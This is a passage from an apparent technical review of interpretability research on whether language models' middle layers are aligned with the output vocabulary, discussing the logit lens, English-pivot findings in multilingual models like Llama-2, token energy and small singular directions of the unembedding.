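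A match with the input embedding is evidence of native alignment only if the model uses the same matrix for the input embedding and the unembedding. The highest cosine can also be high by chance, because it is the best match among all the rows. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's highest cosine with random rows would typically be about 0.07, more than four times the typical size of its cosine with a single random row. Choosing the rows before looking at the vector would make the test stronger.

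Even with the right rows, a middle layer's cosine should be compared with the last layer's. Suppose that the average final state is (4, −1) on texts about queens and (7, 1) on texts about kings. The toy model's unembedding gives the right word in both cases, but the difference between the averages, (−3, −2), has a cosine of only 0.55 with the row difference, (0, −4). The row difference measures gender, while the difference between averages describes how the states change with gender. The covariance-based inner product of Park and colleagues is one way to convert between them. A cosine of 0.55 in a middle layer would therefore not indicate drift if the last layer had the same value.

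Steering effects avoid this difficulty, but a successful steering vector shows only that later layers can use a direction. It does not show whether that direction resembles a row of the unembedding. In the rotated toy network, the middle state for "queen" is (1, 7). Adding (1, 0) to it doubles the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from 0.8 to about 1.6, although the added vector is at right angles to the difference between their rows, because the last layer rotates the vector into the output's coordinates. Real networks can also raise a token's probability by reasoning. For example, a vector for "spider" may promote "8" because later layers compute the number of legs.

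The more useful experiments choose a vector by its projection and then measure its effect. Geva and colleagues searched the 24-layer GPT-2 for neurons whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the activations of ten of them at 3. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten neurons chosen because an automatic grader rated their top tokens as non-toxic lowered the share only to 52.7 per cent, so the particular words mattered. But all ten hand-picked neurons came from layers 14 to 23, where prediction neurons are common, so the experiment supports alignment in the upper part of the network but doesn't test the lower half.

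Results in lower layers are mixed. In experiments on Gemma, Zahedi and colleagues could use unembedding rows to add a capital from an early layer onward, but could rarely use them to swap countries.

### Training a model to keep its states readable

A different training objective can align the middle layers with the output layer more closely than ordinary training does, but in Oskin's experiments it also made the models worse. Oskin added a penalty to the loss for every layer whose logit-lens distribution differed from the final one. Without the penalty, the logits decoded from a middle state were about 75 degrees from the final logits. Increasingly strong penalties reduced this angle to 45, 24, 18 and then 15 degrees. However, perplexity rose from 19 to 28, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 27 to 14 per cent.

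A second penalty constrained only the angle. It brought the middle states to about 13 degrees with hardly any loss of quality. Perplexity averaged 19.5, against 19.2 for the ordinary models, and LAMBADA accuracy averaged 25.8 per cent, against 26.6. These averages exclude unusable models, leaving six of fifteen with the penalty and five of nine without it.

The two kinds of model have nearly the same loss but very different middle layers, as one would expect if the loss fixes the coordinates only at the end. So a working model can be natively aligned, at least at 125 million parameters, but ordinary training doesn't produce alignment in this strong form. This form is stronger than native alignment requires. A model that first writes "king" in the output's coordinates and later replaces it with "queen" would be natively aligned, but the penalty would count the intermediate step against it.

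Being able to read the model's states also did not make its computation readable. In the ordinary models, the feed-forward layers together added 255 to the answer's logit, before the final normalization scaled it down. With the angle penalty, they added 9,103 and attention subtracted 8,113, so the answer depended on what remained after the two nearly cancelled. Looking at a single component of this model would therefore give a badly misleading idea of its prediction.

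Oskin also tried the opposite constraint, which keeps the states of the first half at exactly 90 degrees from the final logits. Six of eight training runs collapsed. When he inserted a fixed rotation into the residual stream at the start of the second half, seven of eight runs reached the quality of the ordinary models. In all, 25 runs with thirteen different rotations trained equally well. The rotation prevents a word written early from reaching the output along its original direction, so a network can train well without this direct path. The network could still compensate by writing early guesses in rotated coordinates.

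Another approach makes individual neurons readable without constraining the states. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* describes feed-forward units that detect two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and combine them as "both" or "the first without the second". In the trained model, 78 per cent of the detectors respond decisively and selectively to their context, but only about half of them write something that decodes to a category of words, even through a tuned lens. The rest mostly carry abstract concepts, which the model spreads over many units. An earlier attempt to tie attention heads' outputs to the vocabulary failed because the heads learned to promote common words regardless of context. The paper therefore constrains only what a unit detects, and the model learns the coordinates in which the unit writes during training.

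## Do multilingual models pass through English in their middle layers?

Multilingual models offer another way to look for intermediate steps that the unembedding can decode. Suppose a model is translating a French word into Chinese, and the logit lens at a middle layer shows its English equivalent. The English word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the simplest explanation is that the middle layer's state lies partly along that word's unembedding row.

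Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues found such readings in the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024). These models' training text is 89.7 per cent English. Only 0.13 per cent is Chinese, but that is still 2.6 billion tokens.

### Prompts with one obvious next word

Tokens such as "an" are common in English, French and German, so the language of a single logit lens reading is often ambiguous. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts whose next word is obvious and belongs to one language. They found 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations.

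Wendler and colleagues set three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt gives four words with their translations, then a fifth word without one. The repetition task has the same layout, but the model only has to copy the word. In the cloze task, the prompt gives two solved examples, and the model then has to name the thing a sentence describes. The tests with Chinese answers used 353 translation prompts (from German, French and Russian) and 139 prompts for each of the other two tasks. They also ran the tasks with French, German and Russian answers.

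One translation prompt pairs the French words for virtue, seat, snow and mountain with their Chinese equivalents. It then gives "fleur" and stops just after the opening quotation mark of the Chinese answer, where the correct next token is 花. The logit lens on the 7B model returns "flower" there in intermediate layers and 花 by the final layer, although the prompt contains no English.

To turn such readings into a curve, Wendler and colleagues define the probability of a language at each layer as

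P(language) = Σ_(t ∈ Start(w)) P(t)

Here w is the correct word in that language, P(t) is the probability that the lens assigns to token t, and Start(w) is the set of tokens that could begin the word. For "flower", the set includes "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", with and without a leading space. For 花, it includes the character and the first byte of its encoding, because Llama-2 can spell characters byte by byte. The English and Chinese probabilities need not add up to 1, because other words can also receive probability.

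"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses the logit lens rather than the tuned lens because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction. If a middle layer encoded "flower" and the final prediction was 花, a well-trained tuned lens would output 花 and hide the evidence of English.

### English rises before the target language

The three models showed the same pattern on the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle layers and then declined, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it, and rose sharply in the last five layers. In the 80-layer 70B model, the English word was the more probable of the two from about layer 41 to layer 70.

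The entropy of the readings followed the same phases. In the first half of the layers, it was about 14 bits, equivalent to about 16,000 equally likely tokens. The maximum for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits. When English became dominant in the 70B model, the entropy fell to between 1 and 2 bits, equivalent to two to four equally likely tokens.

This is good evidence that the upper half of Llama-2 uses the output layer's coordinates for at least some words. If the axes were rotated, the lens would pick the right noun out of 32,000 tokens only by chance. The nearly uniform readings in the lower half don't show whether the axes differ there.

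The pattern was the same for nearly all languages and model sizes. The exception was the repetition task in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word, or faster. Copying a word may depend less on what the English phase contributes, although English still came first when the task was in French, German or Russian.

Wendler and colleagues also tested the 7B model on Estonian, which is rare in its training text. Translation into Estonian showed the usual English phase. In the repetition task, Estonian overtook English in the intermediate layers, much as Chinese did. The cloze task was too hard for the model, whose final success rate was zero. They also tested Chinese prompts on Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, and the results were consistent with those from Llama-2.

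### Why English might be easier to read

The logit lens can return only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. Every Chinese word in the repetition and cloze tests is a single token, but only 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian are. This could skew the results towards English. A middle state might, for example, encode the idea of a flower before it encodes a particular language. The unembedding has a row for "flower", but for the Russian word it may have only a row for the first few letters, which also begin many unrelated words. The lens would then return the English word because no Russian token stands for the whole idea.

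Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where the target language has its own tokens. Their Estonian results don't fit this well, since Estonian overtook English early in the repetition task even though only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token. Tokenization also can't be the whole explanation, because English comes first in the Chinese translation and cloze tasks, where both the Chinese and English words are single tokens.

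Another problem with counting every possible first token is that a high score may come from a fragment that has little to do with flowers. Many English and French words begin with "f", and the first byte of 花 begins 4,096 different characters. To keep the languages apart, Wendler and colleagues dropped words that share a first token with their English translation, such as the French "photographier". After this step and a check for faulty translations, 56 French words remained for repetition and cloze. The results therefore exclude many cognates, the words for which French and English readings are hardest to distinguish. *LinguaMap* (2026) instead decodes a token at every position of the answer and identifies the language from whole words.

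The measure also counts only one word per language. If the lens returns "blossom" where the list has "flower", the word doesn't count toward English's score. This lowers every language's score, but not necessarily by the same amount.

The most serious problem is a general bias towards English. Suppose the meaning encoded in a hidden state fits "flower" and 花 equally well. The training text contains about 690 times as much English as Chinese. If the two words are equally common within their own languages, a model that hasn't yet determined the output language should favour "flower" by about 690 to 1, a log-odds of 6.5. The English phase may then reflect a default towards English rather than a step of translation.

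Differences in the length of unembedding rows could also bias the logit lens toward one language. In the 70B model, the rows have an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Suppose two rows are at the same angle to a hidden state, and the one of average length gives a logit of 10. If the other is one standard deviation longer, it gives a logit of 11.5, which makes its token 4.5 times as likely. The average covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether English rows are longer than Chinese ones.

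Neither frequency nor length explains why the lens produces "flower" instead of "house". A tilt affects the language of the reading but not the concept, so the evidence that the upper layers encode the concept in readable form still holds. One way to measure the tilt is to subtract each token's average logit at the same layer over ordinary text, then compare the languages again.

Some evidence suggests that models default to English. In Wendler and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the 70B model's states and tokens, the English versions of the different answers form a cluster. They take this to suggest that a state gives a high probability to a whole language as well as to one word. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied states between prompts in Gemma 3 4B and found that a push towards English takes effect at layers 15 and 16 of 34, one layer before the sentence's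 content does. They report the same order for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They base this partly on the states' low token energy, a measure of how close the states are to the unembedding rows. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and then works from the translation.

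### Models trained on less English

If the middle layers favor English because of the training text, a different mix of languages should change that. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 with further training, mostly in Japanese; and LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start.

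| Model | Training text | Vocabulary | Middle-layer readings when the answer is Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | 32,000 | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | 43,176 | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | 96,867 | Mainly Japanese |

In LLM-jp, English was almost absent from the middle layers on Japanese repetition and cloze tasks. When the answer was in Chinese or French, which are both rare in its training text, Japanese was more probable than English for Chinese answers but less probable for French ones. In Swallow, both Japanese and English appeared in the middle layers, and English was usually more probable. The one exception to the rule about related languages was Swallow's translation from Chinese to French, where Japanese was more probable.

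Zhong and colleagues used 166 sets of words, with two-character words in Japanese and Chinese, and chose pairs that the two languages write differently. To score a word of several tokens, they fed the correct tokens to the model one at a time and multiplied the lens's probabilities:

P(word) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens avoids counting a shared first fragment as the whole word, but it lowers the scores of words that need many tokens. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.3 each give a score of 0.09. Llama-2's tokenizer splits many Japanese characters into bytes, while Swallow and LLM-jp have larger vocabularies. The models therefore differ in tokenizer as well as training text, and both differences favour Japanese readings in Swallow and LLM-jp.

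In a smaller test, they averaged the change in Swallow's state between layers 26 and 40 over 30 word pairs that are single tokens in both languages. When they added this average vector to a state at layer 26, the lens's top tokens switched from English to Japanese. The largest changes were in a few coordinates. The lens's top tokens at layer 26 were therefore English at least partly because the lens leaves out the average contribution of the later layers. This omission doesn't imply that the axes differ between layers 26 and 40.

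Zhong and colleagues also give an example in which the English phase contained a wrong answer. They asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in in Japan. The answer is April, but the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured September, as in American schools, before the model arrived at April. September appeared at only one layer in the readings from Swallow and at none in those from LLM-jp. If this holds for more questions, the middle layers sometimes contain the answer to a slightly different question, not just the English word for the right answer.

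Other studies also find less English in models with more multilingual training. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared among the lens's readings. In Mandarin, the equivalent appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. The English equivalents were mostly nouns and verbs. This may reflect how the models work, but it may also be because grammatical words such as the French "du" have no single English equivalent to look for. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as the Dutch "water", can't be assigned to either. A baseline, such as how often the German equivalent appears while a model writes French, would make these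 percentages more informative.

The kind of multilingual text may matter as well as the amount. *OpenSeal* (2026) uses Chinese cloze prompts to compare two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which was trained only on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). Both models had an English phase around layer 24 at checkpoints throughout training, but in layers 30 and 31, English was more probable in the model trained only on parallel text.

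### Related languages in Aya-23

Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, looked for languages other than English in Aya-23-8B. They added up the probabilities of all listed synonyms in each of 13 languages and ignored values below 0.1. When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, appeared between layers 20 and 27. In Llama 3.1 8B, English dominated until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained further on Chinese and has about 20,000 extra tokens in its vocabulary, Chinese dominated most layers.

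English still had the highest probability in Aya-23's middle layers. But English is the source language in these examples, so the lens may be picking up the English word in the prompt. The Japanese results are also uncertain, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap probably remains in their word lists. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) avoids the issue by counting both languages as non-English.

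Across 54 translation tasks, Trinley and colleagues report significant differences between Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 for eight languages but name only seven. The language of the answer influenced the readings more than the language of the source word did. However, they applied the unembedding to hidden states before normalization. Without normalization, shorter states give flatter distributions, so more of their readings fall below the 0.1 threshold. Differences between models could therefore come partly from the lengths of their states.

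### Do larger models stay in the language of the prompt?

Model size may matter as well as training text. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. At every fourth layer, they compared the probabilities the lens assigned to the answer choices in the prompt's language and to their English translations. In the smaller models, the prompt's language had the higher probability in the early layers, English in the middle layers, and the prompt's language again in the last layers. Larger models gave relatively more probability to the prompt's language. In Gemma 2 27B, its probability was higher than that of English from layer 22 of 46 onwards.

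This seems to contradict the English phase in the 70B Llama-2 model, but the tasks differ. Lim and colleagues' prompts already contained the answer choices in the prompt's own language, but not their English translations. The model could therefore copy the native text, and Wendler and colleagues found the weakest English phase when the model was copying. Lim and colleagues also feed in the earlier tokens of each answer before scoring the next one, and normalize for length. Once a long answer in Hindi has begun, its remaining tokens are easier to predict, which favours the native version. Small and large models may therefore differ partly because larger models are better at copying.

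In most cases, the choice that ranked highest in the English readings was correct more often than the one that ranked highest in the prompt's language. Languages with stronger native readings also tended to have lower output accuracy, especially in the smaller models. Lim and colleagues conclude that the models lose access to shared knowledge when they leave the English-like space. But a lack of training data in a language could also separately cause both its weak performance and its unusual readings.

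Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* that predictions inside reasoning models develop in much the same way in every language, and broadly as they do in English. The computations could be similar in this way even if none of the middle states decoded to English words.

### Three probes disagree about the same states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the answer depends on the method. On translation prompts like those used for Llama-2, the logit lens showed a strong English phase in Llama-2-7B, a weaker one in Aya-23-8B and the weakest in Apertus-8B, a recent and more multilingual model. They then gave a larger set of models exam questions in ten languages other than English and identified the language of the middle states in three ways. The first two generated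 short continuations with the logit lens and the tuned lens, respectively, and used a separate program to classify them by language. The third fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's states at each layer and assigned each new state to the distribution it resembled most.

The logit lens found English more often than the tuned lens or the Gaussian method, which both favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially large for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In two models with public training checkpoints, the Gaussian method and the logit lens seldom identified the same language at any stage of training. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which method is right because nobody can observe a latent language directly.

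The tuned lens gave the result that Wendler and colleagues expected from a lens trained on the final prediction. The training data probably contributed too, because Bayazit and colleagues trained the translators on text balanced across 27 languages. The trained constants would therefore favour English much less than the original training text of most of these models did.

The Gaussian method is fitted to states grouped by the language of the input, so it can detect traces of that language whether or not they affect the next word. A state can resemble other Turkish states and still have its largest logit on an English noun. The classifier then labels the state Turkish while the unembedding maps it to an English word, and both results are correct because the two methods measure different properties of the state.

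## Does an English reading show that the state lies near the output token vectors?

An English reading shows only that the logit of some English word is well above the rest. A state can produce one even if it lies far from every unembedding row. Wendler and colleagues measured how close Llama-2's states are to these rows and found low closeness even in layers where the logit lens confidently returns English. This is one of their main reasons for saying that the middle layers work with concepts rather than English words. The measurements are hard to interpret, though, because the paper doesn't give the value for a random vector.

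### Token energy and the three phases

The measure, token energy, compares a hidden state h with the row u_t of every token t in a vocabulary of V tokens:

E(h)² = [ (1/V) Σ_t cos²(h, u_t) ] / c, with c = (1/V²) Σ_s Σ_t cos²(u_s, u_t)

The numerator is the mean squared cosine between the state and the rows. Cosines depend only on direction, so the lengths of the state and the rows don't matter. Because the cosines are squared, a row pointing away from the state counts as much as one pointing towards it. The denominator c is the mean squared cosine among the rows, and dividing by it makes the squared energy of the rows average 1. An energy of 20 per cent therefore means that the state's typical cosine with a row is a fifth of the typical cosine between two rows.

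On the translation prompts with Chinese answers, Llama-2 70B went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Token energy | More probable language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues interpret the first phase as processing of the input, such as joining tokens that belong to one word. The states are nearly orthogonal to the rows, so all logits are small and the reading is almost uniform. In the second phase, the state enters a concept space, which is only partly orthogonal to the rows. There it lies closer to the words for the concept in any language, and closest to the English ones. The rest of the state holds other information, including the context and the language the answer should be in. In the third phase, the model selects a word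 and discards information that is no longer needed, which raises the energy.

They illustrate this with a globe. The token rows lie along the equator, with English on one side and Chinese on the other. The state starts at the north pole, moves down towards the concept, and travels along the equator to the Chinese word. They also plotted the energy for the two smaller Llama-2 models and for other tasks and languages, and describe those curves as consistent with the same account.

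Token energy gives this account only limited support. It is the same in the first two phases, so it isn't evidence that the state enters a new region around layer 41. The fall in entropy and the appearance of the right English word are the evidence for that step. Token energy also doesn't show what the rest of the state contains. The Gaussian classifier of Bayazit and colleagues often detected the language of the question in states that the logit lens decoded as English, which fits the idea that the state also records a language. But the classifier uses the whole state, so its results don't show whether that information lies outside the directions of the output token vectors.

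### A confident reading from a twentieth of the state

In a 100-dimensional version of the toy model, the rows are still king = (1, 2), queen = (1, −2) and table = (−1, 0) in the first two coordinates, and zero in the other 98. With gains of 1, every normalized state has length √100 = 10. Such a state can start with (1, −2) and have any values in the other 98 coordinates that bring its length to 10. Only 5 of its 100 units of squared length then lie in the plane of the rows.

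The logits are 5 for "queen", −3 for "king" and −1 for "table", and the softmax gives "queen" 99.7 per cent. The token energy is 23 per cent, and its square is about 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent of the squared length could encode the language, the topic or nothing without changing the reading.

The energy can also change a great deal while the reading stays the same. Suppose that all three rows have a 3 in the third coordinate. A state that starts with (1, −2, 0) now has an energy of 12 per cent. If its third coordinate becomes 5 and the coordinates after it shrink to keep the length at 10, every logit rises by 15 and the energy rises to 58 per cent. The probability of "queen" is still 99.7 per cent, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

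Unembedding rows in real models do share a direction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the mean cosine between an unembedding row and the average of all rows is 0.518 in GPT-2 Small. If Llama-2's rows also share a direction, part of the rise from 20 to 30 per cent in its last ten layers could come from a component that raises all the logits together and has no effect on the prediction.

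### What would a random direction score?

Let x be a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The same holds along any other fixed direction, so the squared cosine between x and any row averages 1/d. Dividing by c gives the baseline:

E(random)² = 1 / (d c)

Llama-2 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so a random direction would have an energy of 20 per cent, or 0.04 when squared, if c were 1 / (8,192 × 0.04) ≈ 0.003. That corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.055 between two rows. The middle states are further from the rows than chance would put them if c is smaller than this, and closer if it is larger. Wendler and colleagues do not report c, so we cannot tell which is true from the figure of 20 per cent alone.

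Other figures in their paper narrow the range a little. The first 25 per cent of the rows' principal components, the directions along which the rows vary most, account for half of the variance, and the first 54 per cent account for 80 per cent. If the variance is spread evenly within each group of components and the rows have no shared direction, the lowest c compatible with these figures is about 1.4/d. A random vector would then score about 85 per cent, and the states in the middle of Llama-2 would align with the rows far less than a random vector does.

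One shared direction is enough to change that conclusion. If each row had a cosine of about 0.23 with it, c would rise to 0.003 and the baseline would drop to 20 per cent. GPT-2 Small's rows have a cosine of 0.518 with their average, so c is at least 0.518⁴ ≈ 0.072. With 768 dimensions, a random direction then has an energy of at most 13 per cent, so an energy of 20 per cent would be above chance in that model.

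The entropy gives a rough second estimate. Llama-2 70B's rows have an average length of 1.52 and its normalized states have a length of √8,192, so a random direction would produce logits with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the logits follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the entropy is σ²/2 natural units below its maximum, or 1.7 bits here. A random direction would therefore give an entropy of about 13.3 bits. This assumes that the gains of the final normalization are 1, and other gains would shift the estimate. The measured entropy in the first 40 layers is about 14 bits, so those states separate the tokens no better than a random vector would. From layer 41 on, the entropy is 1 to 2 bits, far below what a random direction would produce, even though the energy hasn't changed.

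The last layer is a more useful reference point than the rows themselves. Final states have to be in the output layer's coordinates, yet their energy reaches only 30 per cent. The middle layers' 20 per cent is not especially low by comparison, so it is only weak evidence against native alignment.

### One strong match among 32,000 tokens

Averaging over the whole vocabulary can hide the very alignment that produces an English reading. Suppose a state in Llama-2 70B has a cosine of 0.15 with the row for "flower", and that its cosines with the other 31,999 rows are as small as those of a random direction, around 0.011. The logit for "flower" is then

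0.15 × √8,192 × 1.52 ≈ 20.6

while the other logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. The softmax gives "flower" more than 99.9 per cent. If the random baseline is 20 per cent, the energy of this state is 20.06 per cent.

A real state would also align somewhat with the rows for related words such as "flowers" and "blossom", but a few dozen such rows would hardly change the average either. Token energy measures how the state relates to the vocabulary as a whole, while the logit lens gives most of its probability to the few rows that match best. This may be why the energy stays flat at layer 41 while the reading goes from nearly uniform to nearly certain.

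### Signals that the unembedding barely reads

To introduce token energy, Wendler and colleagues suppose that the rows of the unembedding matrix span only part of the space, a "token subspace", so that anything orthogonal to it would not affect the lens's output. They note that this is a simplification. The unembedding matrix of Llama-2 70B has full rank, so every direction in the state affects at least some logits.

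The singular value decomposition shows how large each effect is. It writes the unembedding as

U = Σ_i σ_i a_i v_iᵀ

where the v_i are d directions in the state at right angles to one another, and the a_i are patterns of change across the vocabulary. Moving the state one unit along v_i changes the logits by σ_i a_i. The singular value σ_i therefore measures how strongly the unembedding amplifies that direction. If all rows are first scaled to length 1, token energy is a weighted average over these directions:

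E(h)² = Σ_i λ_i x_i² / Σ_i λ_i²

Here x_i is the component along v_i of the state scaled to length 1, and λ_i is σ_i² as a share of the sum of all the squared singular values. Low energy means that the state is weighted toward directions with small singular values. If the matrix has full rank, no singular value is exactly zero, so where to draw the boundary between token directions and other directions is a choice.

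Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, chose such a boundary for the Llama-2 models. After including the gains in the unembedding, he called the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". The 13B model has one large singular value, whose direction mostly reflects how frequent a token is. The other values form a long tail that drops only at the end. The 7B and 70B models look similar. Some attention heads and feed-forward layers have weights that write mainly into the dark directions.

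Cancedda found that the model uses them mostly for an attention mechanism. He had expected them to carry long-range information that should not interfere with the next word, which is close to what Wendler and colleagues suppose about the part of the state outside the token rows. The weights that an attention head gives to earlier positions must add up to 1, even if none of those positions holds anything useful. Many heads then put their weight on the first token, which serves as an attention sink. In the 13B model, the feed-forward part of layer 3 writes a very long and almost entirely dark vector at the first token. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it, much like the massive activations that Sun and colleagues described. Because the vector is dark, heads that copy from this position presumably add little to the logits.

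To test this, Cancedda removed parts of the spectrum from the state after one layer at a time and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. Removing the dark part, the bottom 5 per cent of the spectrum, after an early layer raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. He then swapped the parts between texts at the same position instead of removing them. This leaves the first token intact, since its state is the same in every text, but gives every other position content from another text. With swapping, the dark part's effect on the loss did not stand out from that of the rest of the spectrum. It stood out again when he filtered only the first token.

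The exchange between texts and the filtering of the first token suggest that, at ordinary positions in Llama-2, the darkest directions have no special role in storing what the text is about. These results don't explain the low energy in the translation experiments, because Wendler and colleagues measured the last token of the prompt and the sink is at the first. Concepts and context could still be stored in directions that the unembedding amplifies moderately. That range does seem to have spare room. After layer 12, Cancedda removed only the quarter of the spectrum between the dark directions and the top 70 per cent, and the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

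He also measured the ratio of the length of a state's dark part to the length of the rest. For the average token in the 13B model, this ratio stayed below 0.75 at every layer he examined, compared with 0.23 for a random direction. A ratio of 0.75 would put 36 per cent of the squared length in the dark 5 per cent of directions, so the typical ratio implies a smaller share. From around layer 13, the ratio was considerably higher for tokens that receive attention from many later positions. The states of these tokens had little similarity to the first token's, however, and Cancedda could not determine whether these tokens are additional sinks.

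### Small singular values can still decide the answer

Later studies seem to have measured related quantities in other models, but not token energy itself. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) has the most relevant result, which undermines the idea that these directions are irrelevant to the next word.

Suppose a model is completing "She poured the milk into the" and is evenly split between "cup" and "glass". Slightly raising one of these logits and lowering the other changes the prediction, while the same change to two implausible words has no noticeable effect. A singular value counts both changes equally because it sums over the whole vocabulary, most of which is implausible in any given context. A direction can therefore have a small singular value and still separate the two plausible words, and token energy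 has the same weakness.

Xu tested this on ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, using the final state at the 128th token of web texts. In each text, he replaced the state's component in the bottom 5 per cent of directions with its average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted distribution and the loss several times as much on average. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48 per cent of texts, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for the random changes.

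The rows of the two leading candidates explain this. The share of their difference that lies in the bottom directions is several times the 5 per cent expected by chance. For two tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, the share is below 5 per cent. Most of the excess also appears for pairs of frequent tokens chosen without regard to the context. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss, and the median text showed little.

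This is hard to reconcile with studies that treat the unembedding's directions with the smallest singular values as separate from prediction. *HARP* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, divides each hidden state into a "semantic" part that the unembedding reads and a "reasoning" part that it filters out. The reasoning part is formally defined by singular values of zero, but in practice the method uses the smallest ones. According to Xu, *HARP* reports that removing this part left the ranking of the top tokens largely unchanged. When he removed it from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states on his own texts, the top token stayed the same in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent when he removed a random component of the same length. The two evaluations used different prompts and scoring, which may explain some of the disagreement.

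*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that the same region holds much of the state's length but has little direct effect on the next token. It used a sparse autoencoder to find features there, and one of them changes the model's confidence through the final normalization, like the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. Xu's result holds whether or not the normalization adjusts to the change, so the bottom directions also affect the logits directly.

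His measurements are the closest available counterpart to token energy in newer models. With the directions defined as in *HARP*, the bottom 5 per cent hold on average 24 per cent of the squared length of the normalized final state in Llama-3.1-8B, 47 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B and 69 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The model decodes final states correctly by definition, so a state can be in the output layer's coordinates and still lie mostly along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. A similar finding in a middle layer would therefore not by itself be evidence of a separate concept space.

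A fairer measure for the middle layers would subtract the average row, give more weight to tokens that are plausible in the context, and report values for random directions and final states for comparison. Xu does most of this at the output, but leaves open whether the pattern holds at earlier layers, where a state also affects the prediction through the layers above it.

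## Is the shared concept space English or neutral between languages?

The English readings and the low token energy leave open what a middle layer of Llama-2 represents when the model is about to translate "fleur" into Chinese. On the English-pivot account, the state represents the English word "flower", which the last layers then translate. On the neutral-concept account, which Wendler and colleagues favour, the state represents the idea of a flower in no particular language, and the unembedding row for "flower" happens to be the closest to it. The logit lens returns "flower" in both cases, so researchers now change the states and check how the model's answer changes.

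### What the two accounts predict

The usual experiment is activation patching, which runs the model on two prompts, copies a state from the first run into the same layer of the second, and lets that second run finish. Suppose the copied state comes from the German word "Buch" (book), and the second prompt asks for a translation from French to Chinese. The table includes a third possibility, that each language has its own concepts.

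| Experiment | English pivot | Neutral concept | Separate concepts for each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the state for "Buch" | 书, the Chinese for "book" | 书 | 书, if the model can translate German into Chinese |
| Copy the average of the states for "book" in five languages | 书 | 书 | A weaker or confused answer |
| Train a model without English | Another pivot language, or no sharing | The same sharing as with English | Little sharing |
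| Translate two German words that have the same English translation | The model mixes them up | The model keeps them apart | The model keeps them apart |

Patching and averaging can rule out separate concepts, but they can't distinguish between the other two accounts. If the model has turned all five words into "book" by the middle layers, averaging their representations still gives "book".

A sharper test would use different meanings that share one word in English. German "Frühling" (the season) and "Feder" (a metal coil) both translate to "spring" in English, but to "printemps" and "ressort" in French. A model translating from German to French would confuse them if it kept only the English word. It might also record which sense of "spring" is intended, but then its state would hold everything that a neutral concept does, and the English and neutral accounts would hardly differ.

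### Changing the concept and the language separately

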